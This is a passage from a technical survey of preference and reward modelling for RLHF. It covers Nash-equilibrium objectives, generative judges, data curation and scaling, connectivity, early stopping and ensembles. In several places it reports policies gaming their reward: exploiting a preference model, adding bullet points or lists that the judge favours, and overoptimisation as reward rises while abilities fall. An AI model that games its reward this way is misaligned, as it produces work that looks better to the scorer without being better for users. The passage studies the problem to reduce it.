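Here $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ beats one from policy $\pi'$. We can think of this as a game in which two players each choose a policy. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching policies. Since the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Munos and colleagues give each player a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.

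In one of their examples, three groups of people judge three responses. Each group has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent, choosing at random. A parameter $\epsilon$ sets the sizes of the groups. At $\epsilon=0.1$, they are:

| Group | Share of people | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | B over A |
| 2 | 38.3% | A over C |
| 3 | 38.3% | C over B |

Everyone in group 1 chooses B over A, and half of the others do too, so B beats A 61.7% of the time. By the same reasoning, A beats C and C beats B, each 69.2% of the time. If people compare all three pairs equally often, A receives the highest Bradley–Terry score, because its average win rate is 53.8%, compared with 50.0% for C and 46.3% for B. Without a KL penalty, maximising the reward produces a policy that always writes A, even though most people prefer B to A.

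The equilibrium policy writes A and B 38.3% of the time each and C 23.3% of the time. We can check this by working out how it does against an opponent that always writes A. It draws level when it also writes A, wins 61.7% of the time when it writes B, and wins 30.8% of the time when it writes C:

$$0.383\times0.5+0.383\times0.617+0.233\times0.308=0.5$$

The result is also 0.5 against an opponent that always writes B or always writes C, so no opponent can do better than 0.5.

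Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single response does, but it doesn't represent the groups in proportion to their size. Group 1 is the smallest, yet the response it favours appears 38.3% of the time, while group 3's appears 23.3% of the time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler counterexample with only two responses. If 51% of people prefer A, the equilibrium policy always writes A, just as reward maximisation would. A shift of two percentage points would make it always write B. The Nash objective mixes responses when majority preferences form a cycle, but it doesn't divide them according to how many people prefer each one.

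The Nash and reward objectives can rank policies differently even when the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly. In an example based on probabilities from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69. A policy that writes the first response two thirds of the time and the second one third of the time has an average score of 0.73. A policy that always writes the third response has a lower average score, 0.69, but the mixed policy wins only 49.5% of comparisons against it. The second response's high score raises the mixed policy's average a lot, but each comparison it wins counts as only one win. The difference matters when something, such as a KL penalty, stops the policy from always writing the second response.

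### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues train a language model towards the equilibrium by having the policy write one summary and an opponent write another. The policy's reward is the predicted probability that its summary wins, minus one half and a KL penalty. A predicted probability of 0.82 gives a reward of 0.32 before the penalty.

A policy trained only against itself may cycle, repeatedly shifting to whatever responses beat its current ones. The researchers' method, Nash-MD, instead trains it against a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that an idealised version, which stores the probability of every response in a table, converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. The version for language models is an approximation without that guarantee.

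The researchers compared the resulting policies on summaries of Reddit posts, using about 2,000 samples for each pair of policies. PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google language model, judged the summaries instead of people. The best Nash-MD policy beat a policy trained with ordinary RLHF 59.8% of the time. Three other blends won between 50.1% and 56.1% of the time, and the two that relied most on the reference policy lost more often than they won. A policy trained by pure self-play won 48.9% of the time. A policy trained only to beat the reference policy did so 94.3% of the time, but it won only 14.8% of its comparisons with the RLHF policy. The researchers suspect that it had learned to exploit the preference model in comparisons with that one opponent.

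Munos and colleagues say they ran the experiment to show that the method works in practice, not that it is better than RLHF. The two approaches used different preference models, so the 59.8% might partly reflect the quality of those models. They also tried several blends and KL penalties, and the 59.8% comes from the best blend. Others have since used the same objective. For example, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) train image generators with it in *Towards General Preference Alignment*.

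### How much the data still matter

When people's choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the scores depend on which pairs they compared. Munos and colleagues argue that a pairwise model essentially avoids this problem. For each pair, the output that minimises the loss is the share of people who prefer the first response. Showing the pair more often gives errors on it more weight in the loss but doesn't change that output. A developer could therefore keep the same network between rounds of training and add new comparisons.

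The argument holds if the network can represent any pattern of preferences and has unlimited data on every pair that matters. Real networks have limited capacity and data, and all pairs share the same weights, so reducing the error on common pairs can increase it on rare ones. If people never compare A with C, the loss doesn't include that pair, and the network's prediction for it depends on how it generalises from other pairs. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, the predictions may still depend on where the data came from. Their experiment used a single round of comparisons, so it didn't test whether a pairwise model loses less accuracy as the policy changes.

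A pairwise model may need broader data than a scalar model. For 100 responses to a prompt, a scalar model has to learn 100 scores, while an unrestricted pairwise model has to learn 4,950 probabilities, one for each pair. The Nash objective requires still broader data, because predictions must be accurate against every possible opponent. *REBEL* (2024) notes that its guarantee for this objective needs much better coverage than its guarantee for ordinary rewards. For example, suppose each of two policies writes its favoured response ten times as often as the policy that supplied the data. When the two policies compete, that pair of responses comes up 100 times as often as it does in the data.

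That requirement may be stricter than necessary. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives a method whose guarantee doesn't depend on the worst-covered opponent, though the guarantee still weakens when the data provide little information about the equilibrium policy's own comparisons.

### Judges that write out their reasons

The pairwise networks described so far output a probability without explaining it. A generative reward model writes an assessment of both responses before choosing one. Developers typically train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding assessments that end in the choice people made. To train a policy with the model's choices, they can run a tournament among several responses and convert the results into scores.

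Writing reasons seems to help large models more than small ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges across seven sets of comparisons. Its 7-billion-parameter judge averaged about 63%, well below the 69% of an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. Its 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73%, slightly above the 72% of a 70-billion-parameter scalar model.

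The usual training reward does not depend on the quality of the judge's reasons. In mathematics, a faulty argument rarely leads to the right answer, but a judge with two options can guess correctly half the time. In the same paper, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed assessments, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a small specialised judge.

In an example from *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), someone says that their presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and the other is cold and clinical. The judge correctly picks the sympathetic one, but does so because it uses bullet points. If this judge supplied the reward, a policy could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy. The table shows how often correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 comparisons came with unsound reasons.

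| Judge | Accuracy of verdicts | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |

Stronger models gave much sounder reasons, so the best judges of late 2026 probably do better still. Gemini 3 Pro's figure is somewhat suspect, because it also condensed the human judges' reasons into a reference answer and decided whether each model's reasons, including its own, matched it.

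The difference in reasons may have practical consequences. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B have almost the same accuracy, but when Lai and colleagues used each to train a policy, the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse on tests of its abilities even as its reward rose. With only two judges, we can't be sure that the unsound reasons caused this.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They split the human judges' explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate points and count how many an AI judge also makes when it may list only a fixed number of reasons, such as five. The best models recovered only about 40% of the human judges' points. Their other reasons weren't necessarily wrong, since an AI judge may make a valid point that the human judge didn't mention. In one comparison, a user had asked for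 advertisements within a limit of 100, which the human judge took to mean characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred, but o3 noticed that the other response broke the limit, whereas o3-mini praised the preferred response for stating that it was under 100 characters and for using emoji.

Several groups now train judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts, using the explanations that ordinary preference training discards. Lai and colleagues reward a judge only if its verdict is correct and its reasons match the reference. In their 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of unsound reasons from 40.0% to 29.2%, while training on verdicts alone increased it to 46.9%. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a second network to predict how well a judge's assessment would match a human one, so most comparisons don't need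 a written explanation. AI judges preferred answers from a policy trained with this reward model 52% of the time, compared with 39% for a policy whose reward model learned from verdicts alone.

Even when a judge's explanation matches a human's, the judge could have chosen a response first and then generated a plausible justification. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, therefore check whether a judge's reasons are valid and support its verdict, without comparing them to a reference explanation. They train the judge to prefer the better-justified assessments when several reach the same correct verdict. This makes the written argument more coherent, but it can't establish that the network relied on it.

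## How error changes with the amount and choice of comparisons

Every preference model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so chance affects what it learns. More comparisons reduce this estimation error, at a rate that depends on which responses people compared.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues isolate estimation error by assuming that true scores exist and that the network can represent them exactly. They find that two quantities then control how often the network misranks a pair.

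The margin is the difference between the true scores of two responses. If the network's estimate of a margin of 2 is off by 1 point, the network still ranks the pair correctly. The same error on a margin of 0.1 could reverse the order.

Connectivity measures how well the comparisons settle the differences that matter in use:

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test}}(f-g)}$$

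Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the network could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the difference between the scores $f$ gives to the two responses in a pair. The numerator measures how much $f$ and $g$ disagree about the pairs in the data. The denominator measures how much they disagree about the responses the developer wants to score, ignoring any constant added to the scores of all responses to a prompt. When $\lambda$ is small, two functions can fit the data almost equally well and still rank other responses very differently.

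Suppose a dataset has two short answers to a prompt, A and B, and two long ones, C and D. People prefer A to B 70% of the time and C to D 70% of the time, but nobody compares a short answer with a long one. The network can learn that A should score 0.85 more than B, and C 0.85 more than D, but not whether the long answers are better than the short ones. Adding 5 to both long answers' scores, or subtracting 5, changes none of its predictions about the data. Connectivity is zero, and more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't raise it.

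Connectivity rises to 0.04 if 1% of the comparisons are between B and C, to 0.78 if A–B, B–C and C–D are equally common, and to 2.67 if all six pairs are. If 1% of 10,000 comparisons link the clusters, the estimated gap between short and long answers depends on only 100 votes. Its standard error is about 0.2 if those votes split evenly, compared with 0.03 for the gap between A and B.

Shared features can partly make up for such gaps, since the network can learn a single weight for correctness from both clusters. But it can't learn how much people value length from pairs whose responses are equally long.

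Pukdee and colleagues combine the two quantities in a guarantee that holds, with high probability, for any threshold $k>0$:

$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;\Pr\big(\text{margin}\ge k\big)\;-\;D\,\frac{\text{Comp}}{k^2\lambda}$$

The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$. The second allows for pairs whose estimation error might exceed $k$. $D$ is a constant, and Comp measures how flexible the network is relative to the amount of data. Comp typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the connectivity weakens the guarantee as much as discarding three quarters of the data. The guarantee is for the worst case, and a real network may do much better.

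In simulations, spreading the true scores out evenly without changing their order made the network more accurate, especially when data were scarce. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was very low, but high connectivity didn't ensure good accuracy. The researchers also trained four versions of a small scoring layer, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real dataset, and tested them on UltraFeedback pairs labeled by an existing reward model.

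| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (mainly safety) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Accuracy was higher on the Reddit data than on the two datasets that emphasise safety, despite smaller margins, and Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to connectivity. But accuracy was also slightly higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than on Anthropic's data, even though PKU-SafeRLHF has a similar margin and about a quarter of the connectivity. The margins are also the network's own estimates, because the true scores are unknown.

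### When a policy trusts a thinly supported score

Estimation error does more harm when a policy selects the response with the highest score. Suppose each of 100 responses loses to response A 60% of the time, and people compare each one with A only four times. Two or three of them will probably win all four comparisons by luck, and a policy that selects the highest fitted score will choose one of these over A.

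In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, more comparisons make the fitted weights more accurate in the feature directions that the data cover. A policy that maximises the fitted score can still do badly, because it may choose responses whose features lie outside those directions.

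Their solution is to judge a policy by a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest score that remains plausible given the data. If a response wins four out of four comparisons with A, the 95% lower bound on its chance of beating A is only 47%, so a cautious policy would stay with A. After eight wins out of eight, the bound is 69%, and the policy would switch.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this cautious policy does well if the comparisons adequately cover the responses that the best policy would give. They needn't cover every bad response, because the policy avoids responses with little evidence in their favour. But it also avoids good responses that people rarely compared. Calculating a reliable bound is much harder for a large network, which learns its own features, than for a weighted sum of known features.

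### What happens with millions of comparisons

Collecting tens of millions of human judgements would be very expensive, so *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used votes from public forums. For each question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the researchers took two answers with different net votes and treated the one with more as preferred. They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on the resulting comparisons, about 15 million in total, in a single pass through the data.

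The choice of forum had a large effect on the RewardBench score. In a preliminary test with 800,000 comparisons from each source, training on StackExchange gave 84.4%, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Using only StackExchange's mathematics site gave 83.3%, even though few of the test questions resemble its posts.

As the amount of data grew, the loss fell steadily for all three sizes of network on adversarial tests, where the worse response looks good but contains an error or misses the point. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the largest network improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter network improved only slightly on some of these tests and got worse on others, and the smallest did not improve on any. On subjective tests, which record what Arena visitors, trained human judges or GPT-4 preferred, the loss soon levelled off or rose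 for every size.

Wang and colleagues think that style explains much of this. Early in training, the network predicted the winner in 82% of held-out forum pairs where the longer answer had won, but in only 57% where the shorter one had. Accuracy then rose steadily on pairs won by the shorter answer and barely changed on the others, so the network was relying less on length. If Arena visitors and GPT-4 reward length and formatting, a network that relies less on these features will seem to get worse.

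The team tested this by correcting for length and formatting. The 72-billion-parameter network then beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the two sets of human judgements, though not on GPT-4's. More training data still did not help, and the team could not explain why. Growing overconfidence can't fully explain it either, because the correction also rescaled the scores.

A second test also supports the style explanation. The team used the networks to choose the best of 256 answers to each prompt and had AI judges grade the choices. On Arena Hard, where the judge's instructions include conciseness as a criterion, the results improved until the networks had trained on about 10 million comparisons. On AlpacaEval, where the judge picks the better answer, the largest network did best after 0.6 million.

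Noisy labels could also produce a plateau, because they limit how low the loss can go. Another possible explanation is that the forum's voters want different things from the people in the subjective tests. The network's accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept improving, so it was still learning what StackExchange voters like, but that knowledge may have stopped helping it predict other people's choices.

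Training and testing on votes from the same source avoids this last problem. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, using up to 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 language models. Their network takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry score for each model. They trained versions with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 41,507 other votes. Predictions improved with more votes and with larger networks, and showed no sign of the plateau seen in WorldPM's subjective tests.

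So scaling can improve the prediction of subjective votes, at least when the training votes come from the same population. But this doesn't directly test WorldPM's result, because Prompt-to-Leaderboard does not take the responses as input. It learns which models tend to win on which kinds of prompt, and may miss what makes one answer better than another.

The experiment also shows how a network can make better use of limited votes. SQL database queries make up 0.6% of Arena prompts, and a stable ranking for them would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Frick and colleagues estimate that collecting that many SQL votes would take around a million votes across all prompts. Their network can instead apply what it learned from other prompts. Averaging its predictions over 100 to 250 prompts from a category nearly reproduced the ranking from a conventional analysis of that category's votes.

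Forum votes can also help networks predict subjective preferences, after some further training. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter networks on about 7,000 comparisons by trained human judges. The one that had first learned from StackExchange votes predicted 66.7% of Arena votes correctly, compared with 64.8% for the other.

### Quantity and curation

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) makes the strongest case for checking data before adding more. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million public comparisons, called SynPref-40M, and kept 26 million to train scalar reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. Over 99% of the comparisons contained prompts or responses written by language models.

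The first stage of their curation had eight rounds. People checked a small set of comparisons using detailed guidelines, search engines and language models. The team tested its current reward model on these human-checked pairs and looked for unchecked pairs similar to the ones the model got wrong. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts, and the team retrained the reward model on the results.

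The second stage used no human labour. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked comparisons. The team then kept a public comparison if its label agreed with this model and with either the best model from the first stage or the language-model judges.

People therefore checked only a small part of the data, which Liu and colleagues put at fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of the final 26 million. The number may have been much lower, because they also report 2,000 to 3,000 checks a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At their estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, checking 500,000 pairs would cost $50,000 to $350,000, and checking all 26 million would cost $2.6 million to $18.2 million.

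To separate the effect of quantity from that of curation, the team experimented on an earlier collection of 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to its starting data brought almost no improvement. In a related test, training on all the popular public datasets together gave an average score of 68.9 across seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. By contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a curated sample of about 290,000 comparisons beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

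The next table shows the average scores after all eight rounds of the first stage.

| Training data | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with their labels reversed | 83.0 |

Filtering removes comparisons, so the improvement from 72.2 to 79.0 can't come from a larger dataset. The last row is harder to interpret because reversing the labels also adds data. In a separate check on second-stage data, people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels.

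Human judgement helped most when people had guidance and tools. In a smaller experiment, a starting model scored 71.0. Data from people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Giving people a description of the task and guidelines for judging it raised the score to 72.1, and the full procedure, which added search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2.

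These results don't prove that human checks will always be necessary. The language models that did the labelling date from 2025 or earlier, and the team couldn't afford to use the strongest ones throughout. About three quarters of the comparisons had fairly objective answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that on subjective questions, filtering out labels that disagree with a reward model may also remove minority preferences.

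Unchecked data failed here, whereas WorldPM succeeded with 15 million forum comparisons. A likely reason is that WorldPM used one source with a fairly consistent standard, while the public datasets follow many standards. When Liu and colleagues mixed comparisons that expressed opposite preferences, their networks tended to learn superficial cues such as formatting.

### Measuring the quality of a dataset

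An earlier study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), found that networks tolerate many wrong labels, which makes the benefit of curation look puzzling. The study proposed three ways to compare preference datasets and applied them to Anthropic's data, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Arena votes, using networks with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

The first measure, effective sample size, tracks how much accuracy improves as the dataset grows. Each doubling of PKU-SafeRLHF raised accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, the largest gain of the four datasets. The 7-billion-parameter networks gained less from doubling than the smaller ones. On RewardBench, a dataset's relevance to the task mattered more than its size. More data often didn't help and sometimes hurt, and networks trained on 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF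 could outperform those trained on 140,000 from Anthropic.

The second measure is tolerance of label noise. With 30% of the labels reversed at random, the networks kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Random reversals at this rate weaken a preference without changing its direction. If people choose the better response 80% of the time, the labels still favor it 62% of the time after 30% of them are reversed. The fitted score difference falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but the better response still scores higher.

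These percentages make the networks look more robust than they are, because random guessing gives 50% accuracy. If a network's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave about 55%, barely better than chance. Smaller score differences also give the KL penalty more influence in reinforcement learning.

Consistent mistakes, such as a habit of preferring confident but wrong answers, don't cancel out the way random reversals do. This may be why curation helped Liu and colleagues so much even though networks tolerate random noise.

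The third measure, information content, measures how much the two responses in a pair differ. Shen and colleagues converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the two lists were. Paired responses were much more alike in Anthropic's data than in UltraFeedback. Training only on pairs with less similar responses often helped the smallest network, but for networks with a billion parameters or more, it worked about as well as training on a random sample of the same size.

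### Choosing which pairs to label

A developer with a fixed budget can try to choose the most useful pairs, a strategy called active selection. If one response wins with probability $p$ and the Bradley–Terry formula holds, the information one vote provides about the score difference is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.05 when one response wins 95% of the time, so a vote on a near tie provides about five times as much information.

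A single label is also least reliable for near ties. If 55% of people prefer one response, it takes about 270 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. If 80% prefer it, about seven votes are enough. Judges may also be careless or inconsistent about close calls, which the formula doesn't account for. Labels for easy pairs are much more reliable, but the network can usually predict them already.

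In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, connectivity was highest, at 3.97, when they chose a mixture of rejected responses that leaned slightly towards low-scoring ones. It was 3.28 when they chose rejected responses uniformly at random, and below 0.04 when they chose almost only the worst responses or almost only the best.

A pair that is hard for the network may be easy for a person, and such pairs are especially useful. Liu and colleagues looked for them using comparisons that people had already checked. They retrieved eight similar unchecked pairs for each comparison the reward model got wrong, four if the model gave the correct choice a 60% probability, and one if it gave 90%. People also prioritised pairs with objective answers and discarded those they could not decide. The team didn't compare this retrieval rule with random selection, so we don't know how much human labour the rule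 itself saved.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection more directly, using simulated judgements. Its method collects quick ratings as well as comparisons, and uses active selection to concentrate the comparisons on the items that seem best. With the same total budget, this combination ranked items more accurately than ratings or comparisons alone when the order of the top items mattered most. The study did not measure any saving in human labels.

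The method treats each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score it also learns. This connects every rated response to the same reference point. In the example with two clusters, ratings of A, B, C and D would indicate whether people prefer the long answers, even if nobody compared a long answer with a short one. This works only if judges rate long and short answers by the same standard.

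## Errors from starting weights, random seeds and shortcuts

When many networks would fit the same comparisons about equally well, the one training produces depends on how long it runs, the language model it starts from, the random seed, and which features of the text most easily predict people's choices.

### Confidence from a single label

Suppose one person compared two responses and chose A. The loss is 0.31 if the network scores A 1 point higher than the other response, 0.007 at 5 points and 0.00005 at 10, and it keeps falling as the gap widens. At a gap of 5, the network already predicts that 99.3% of people would choose A, based on one person's choice. The updates shrink as the gap grows, so in the simplest case each extra point takes about 2.7 times as many training steps as the one before. The network's confidence therefore depends partly on when training stops.

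In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) show how a single comparison can ruin a ranking. In their example, response A has a true score of 1, and B and C have true scores of 0. People compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. The one person who compares A with C has a 27% chance of picking C. If that person picks C, the loss is lowest when C scores infinitely higher than A, and a policy that maximises the score would always write C.

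Stopping early prevents this. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all responses start with equal scores, one training step over the whole dataset moves each score in proportion to that response's wins minus losses. A typically has about 730 wins and 270 losses, B has the reverse, and C has a single win. After one step, A is far ahead of C even though C won their only comparison. But these scores also reflect how often people compared each response. C is well ahead of B, for example, although the two are equally good.

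Developers can also add a penalty for large gaps, which gives the loss a lowest point. If the penalty is 0.01 times the square of the gap, a single vote produces a gap of about 2.8 and a confidence of 94%. If it is 0.001 times the square, the gap is about 4.7 and the confidence is 99%. The developer can't determine from one vote which confidence is right.

Soft labels also limit the gap between scores, and Zhu and colleagues' method softens labels automatically. After each pass through the data, it replaces every label with a mixture of the old label and the network's own prediction. With the weights from their experiments, a label of 1 becomes 0.72 if the network gave the recorded winner a 60% chance, and the score gap that best fits that label is 0.94. When a pair has many votes, the scores approach the true proportions before the labels change much, but with few votes the labels drift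 towards 50% and the scores stay close together.

They tested this on prompts and responses from Anthropic's dataset, labeled by a larger reward model. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the loss with softened labels kept falling. The method still relies on stopping training in time. In their equations, a pair with conflicting votes stops changing only when its label reaches 50% and its gap reaches zero.

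### Why one or two passes are usual

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's preference model for a single pass through the data. Training for several passes quickly overfitted the model and clearly worsened its loss on held-out comparisons. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered much less, and changing it by up to 50% gave similar results.

Later researchers have usually made one or two passes through the training data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used two passes with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. A third pass brought no improvement. It used only one pass when training all the weights, which makes overfitting more likely. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained until accuracy on held-out comparisons stopped rising, usually after one or two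 passes. Accuracy had not dropped significantly even after five.

Loss can get worse while accuracy stays the same, because overconfidence doesn't change which response scores higher. Suppose a network ranks three quarters of new pairs correctly. Its average loss is 0.56 if the two scores in every pair are 1 point apart, and 1.26 if they are 5 points apart. The size of the gap matters in reinforcement learning but not in best-of-N sampling.

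One pass over the training data is therefore a sensible default, but not a firm rule. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports the best reward model its researchers trained for each of 18 combinations of starting model and training data, and eight of those models were trained for two passes.

### What the starting model contributes

A short training run leaves much of the original language model in place. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for the original model's influence in ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model had scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one had scored variations of "Freedom"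 highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

The researchers measured such differences with a psychological word list. Its agency words concern individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and its communion words concern relationships (love, friends, family). They asked 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the difference isn't just each family scoring certain words highly regardless of the question.

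The differences were a matter of degree, at about 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a medium-sized effect. On average, the ten highest-scoring words for the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while those for the Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words.

A second word list covered five moral values. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. The difference clearly reversed for the negative questions only with care, so the evidence for the other four values is weaker.

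The split between agency and communion was already present in the language models before preference training. Christian and colleagues found it in the word probabilities of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions. They also compared larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 pairings, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model more towards "Love", and the gap mostly grew with model size.

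The researchers then trained reward models from the small Llama and Gemma models, using identical settings and comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons from a public collection called Skywork, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to largely eliminate it.

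More data did not always help. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after 106,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between public Llama- and Gemma-based models trained on 632,000 comparisons and then on Skywork. Those models used the method from *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, which keeps the layer that predicts the next word and trains the network to preserve its ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues point out that this may also preserve the starting model's biases, so we can't tell how much the amount of data mattered.

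The study mostly tested one-word answers, although the earlier work found similar patterns in longer ones. The controlled runs used only models with 2 or 3 billion parameters and tracked only agency and communion. It has no human answers to the same questions, so it doesn't show which models are closer to human opinion. Even so, models trained identically ended up with different preferences, so the comparisons alone didn't determine the scores.

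The starting model affects a reward model's abilities as well as its values. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

### Random seeds and averaging

Two networks with the same design, data and settings can still give different outputs. Training uses random numbers to set the initial weights and order the data, and these numbers depend on a starting value called a seed.

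Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much the seed matters. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then trained each copy on preference data five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models of each size for each task. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, their choices differed more than half the time.

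Some of these disagreements may have been between summaries of nearly equal quality. But when one reward model selected the summaries, models from other pretraining runs scored them much lower than it did. Models from the same pretraining run scored them higher than models from other runs did, which suggests that they shared some of the selecting model's mistakes. The gap remained at the largest size, 3 billion parameters.

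If networks make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Eisenstein and colleagues used their largest reward models to choose among sampled summaries, then had an even larger reward model compare the choices with the policy's ordinary output. The choices of a single model won 85.3% of the time. Those made by averaging five models from one pretraining run won 87.3%, and those made by averaging five models from different pretraining runs won 90%. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models, so it may have shared some of their errors. But PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons, also rated the averages' choices above those of single models.

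Slightly earlier, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Each of their ensembles had five small reward models built on the same pretrained network. They compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Suppose five networks score one response 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.0, and all of them score another 1.4 (invented figures). The mean favours the first response, by 1.6 to 1.4, because of a single high score that may be a mistake. The lowest score for that response is 0.9, and subtracting half the variance from its mean gives 0.88, so both cautious methods favour the second.

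Coste and colleagues used these methods to choose from up to 12,500 answers. Groups of models improved the chosen answer's quality over a single model by about 30% when the training labels were clean and by about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. With the noisy labels, taking the mean still led to overoptimisation, while the two cautious methods avoided it. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the mean usually did about as well as the more cautious combinations.

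The difference in their conclusions probably comes from the data. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, a larger reward model supplied the labels and also defined the true quality, so the only wrong labels were random ones. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons, from which all the networks could learn the same misleading patterns. In their helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained lists. After reinforcement learning against each of five reward models, the share of answers with lists rose to roughly half for three of them, and it rose by a similar amount after training against the average of all five.

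Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain what averaging can and can't fix. We can write network $i$'s score as

$$r_i(x,y)=r^*(x,y)+b(x,y)+e_i(x,y)$$

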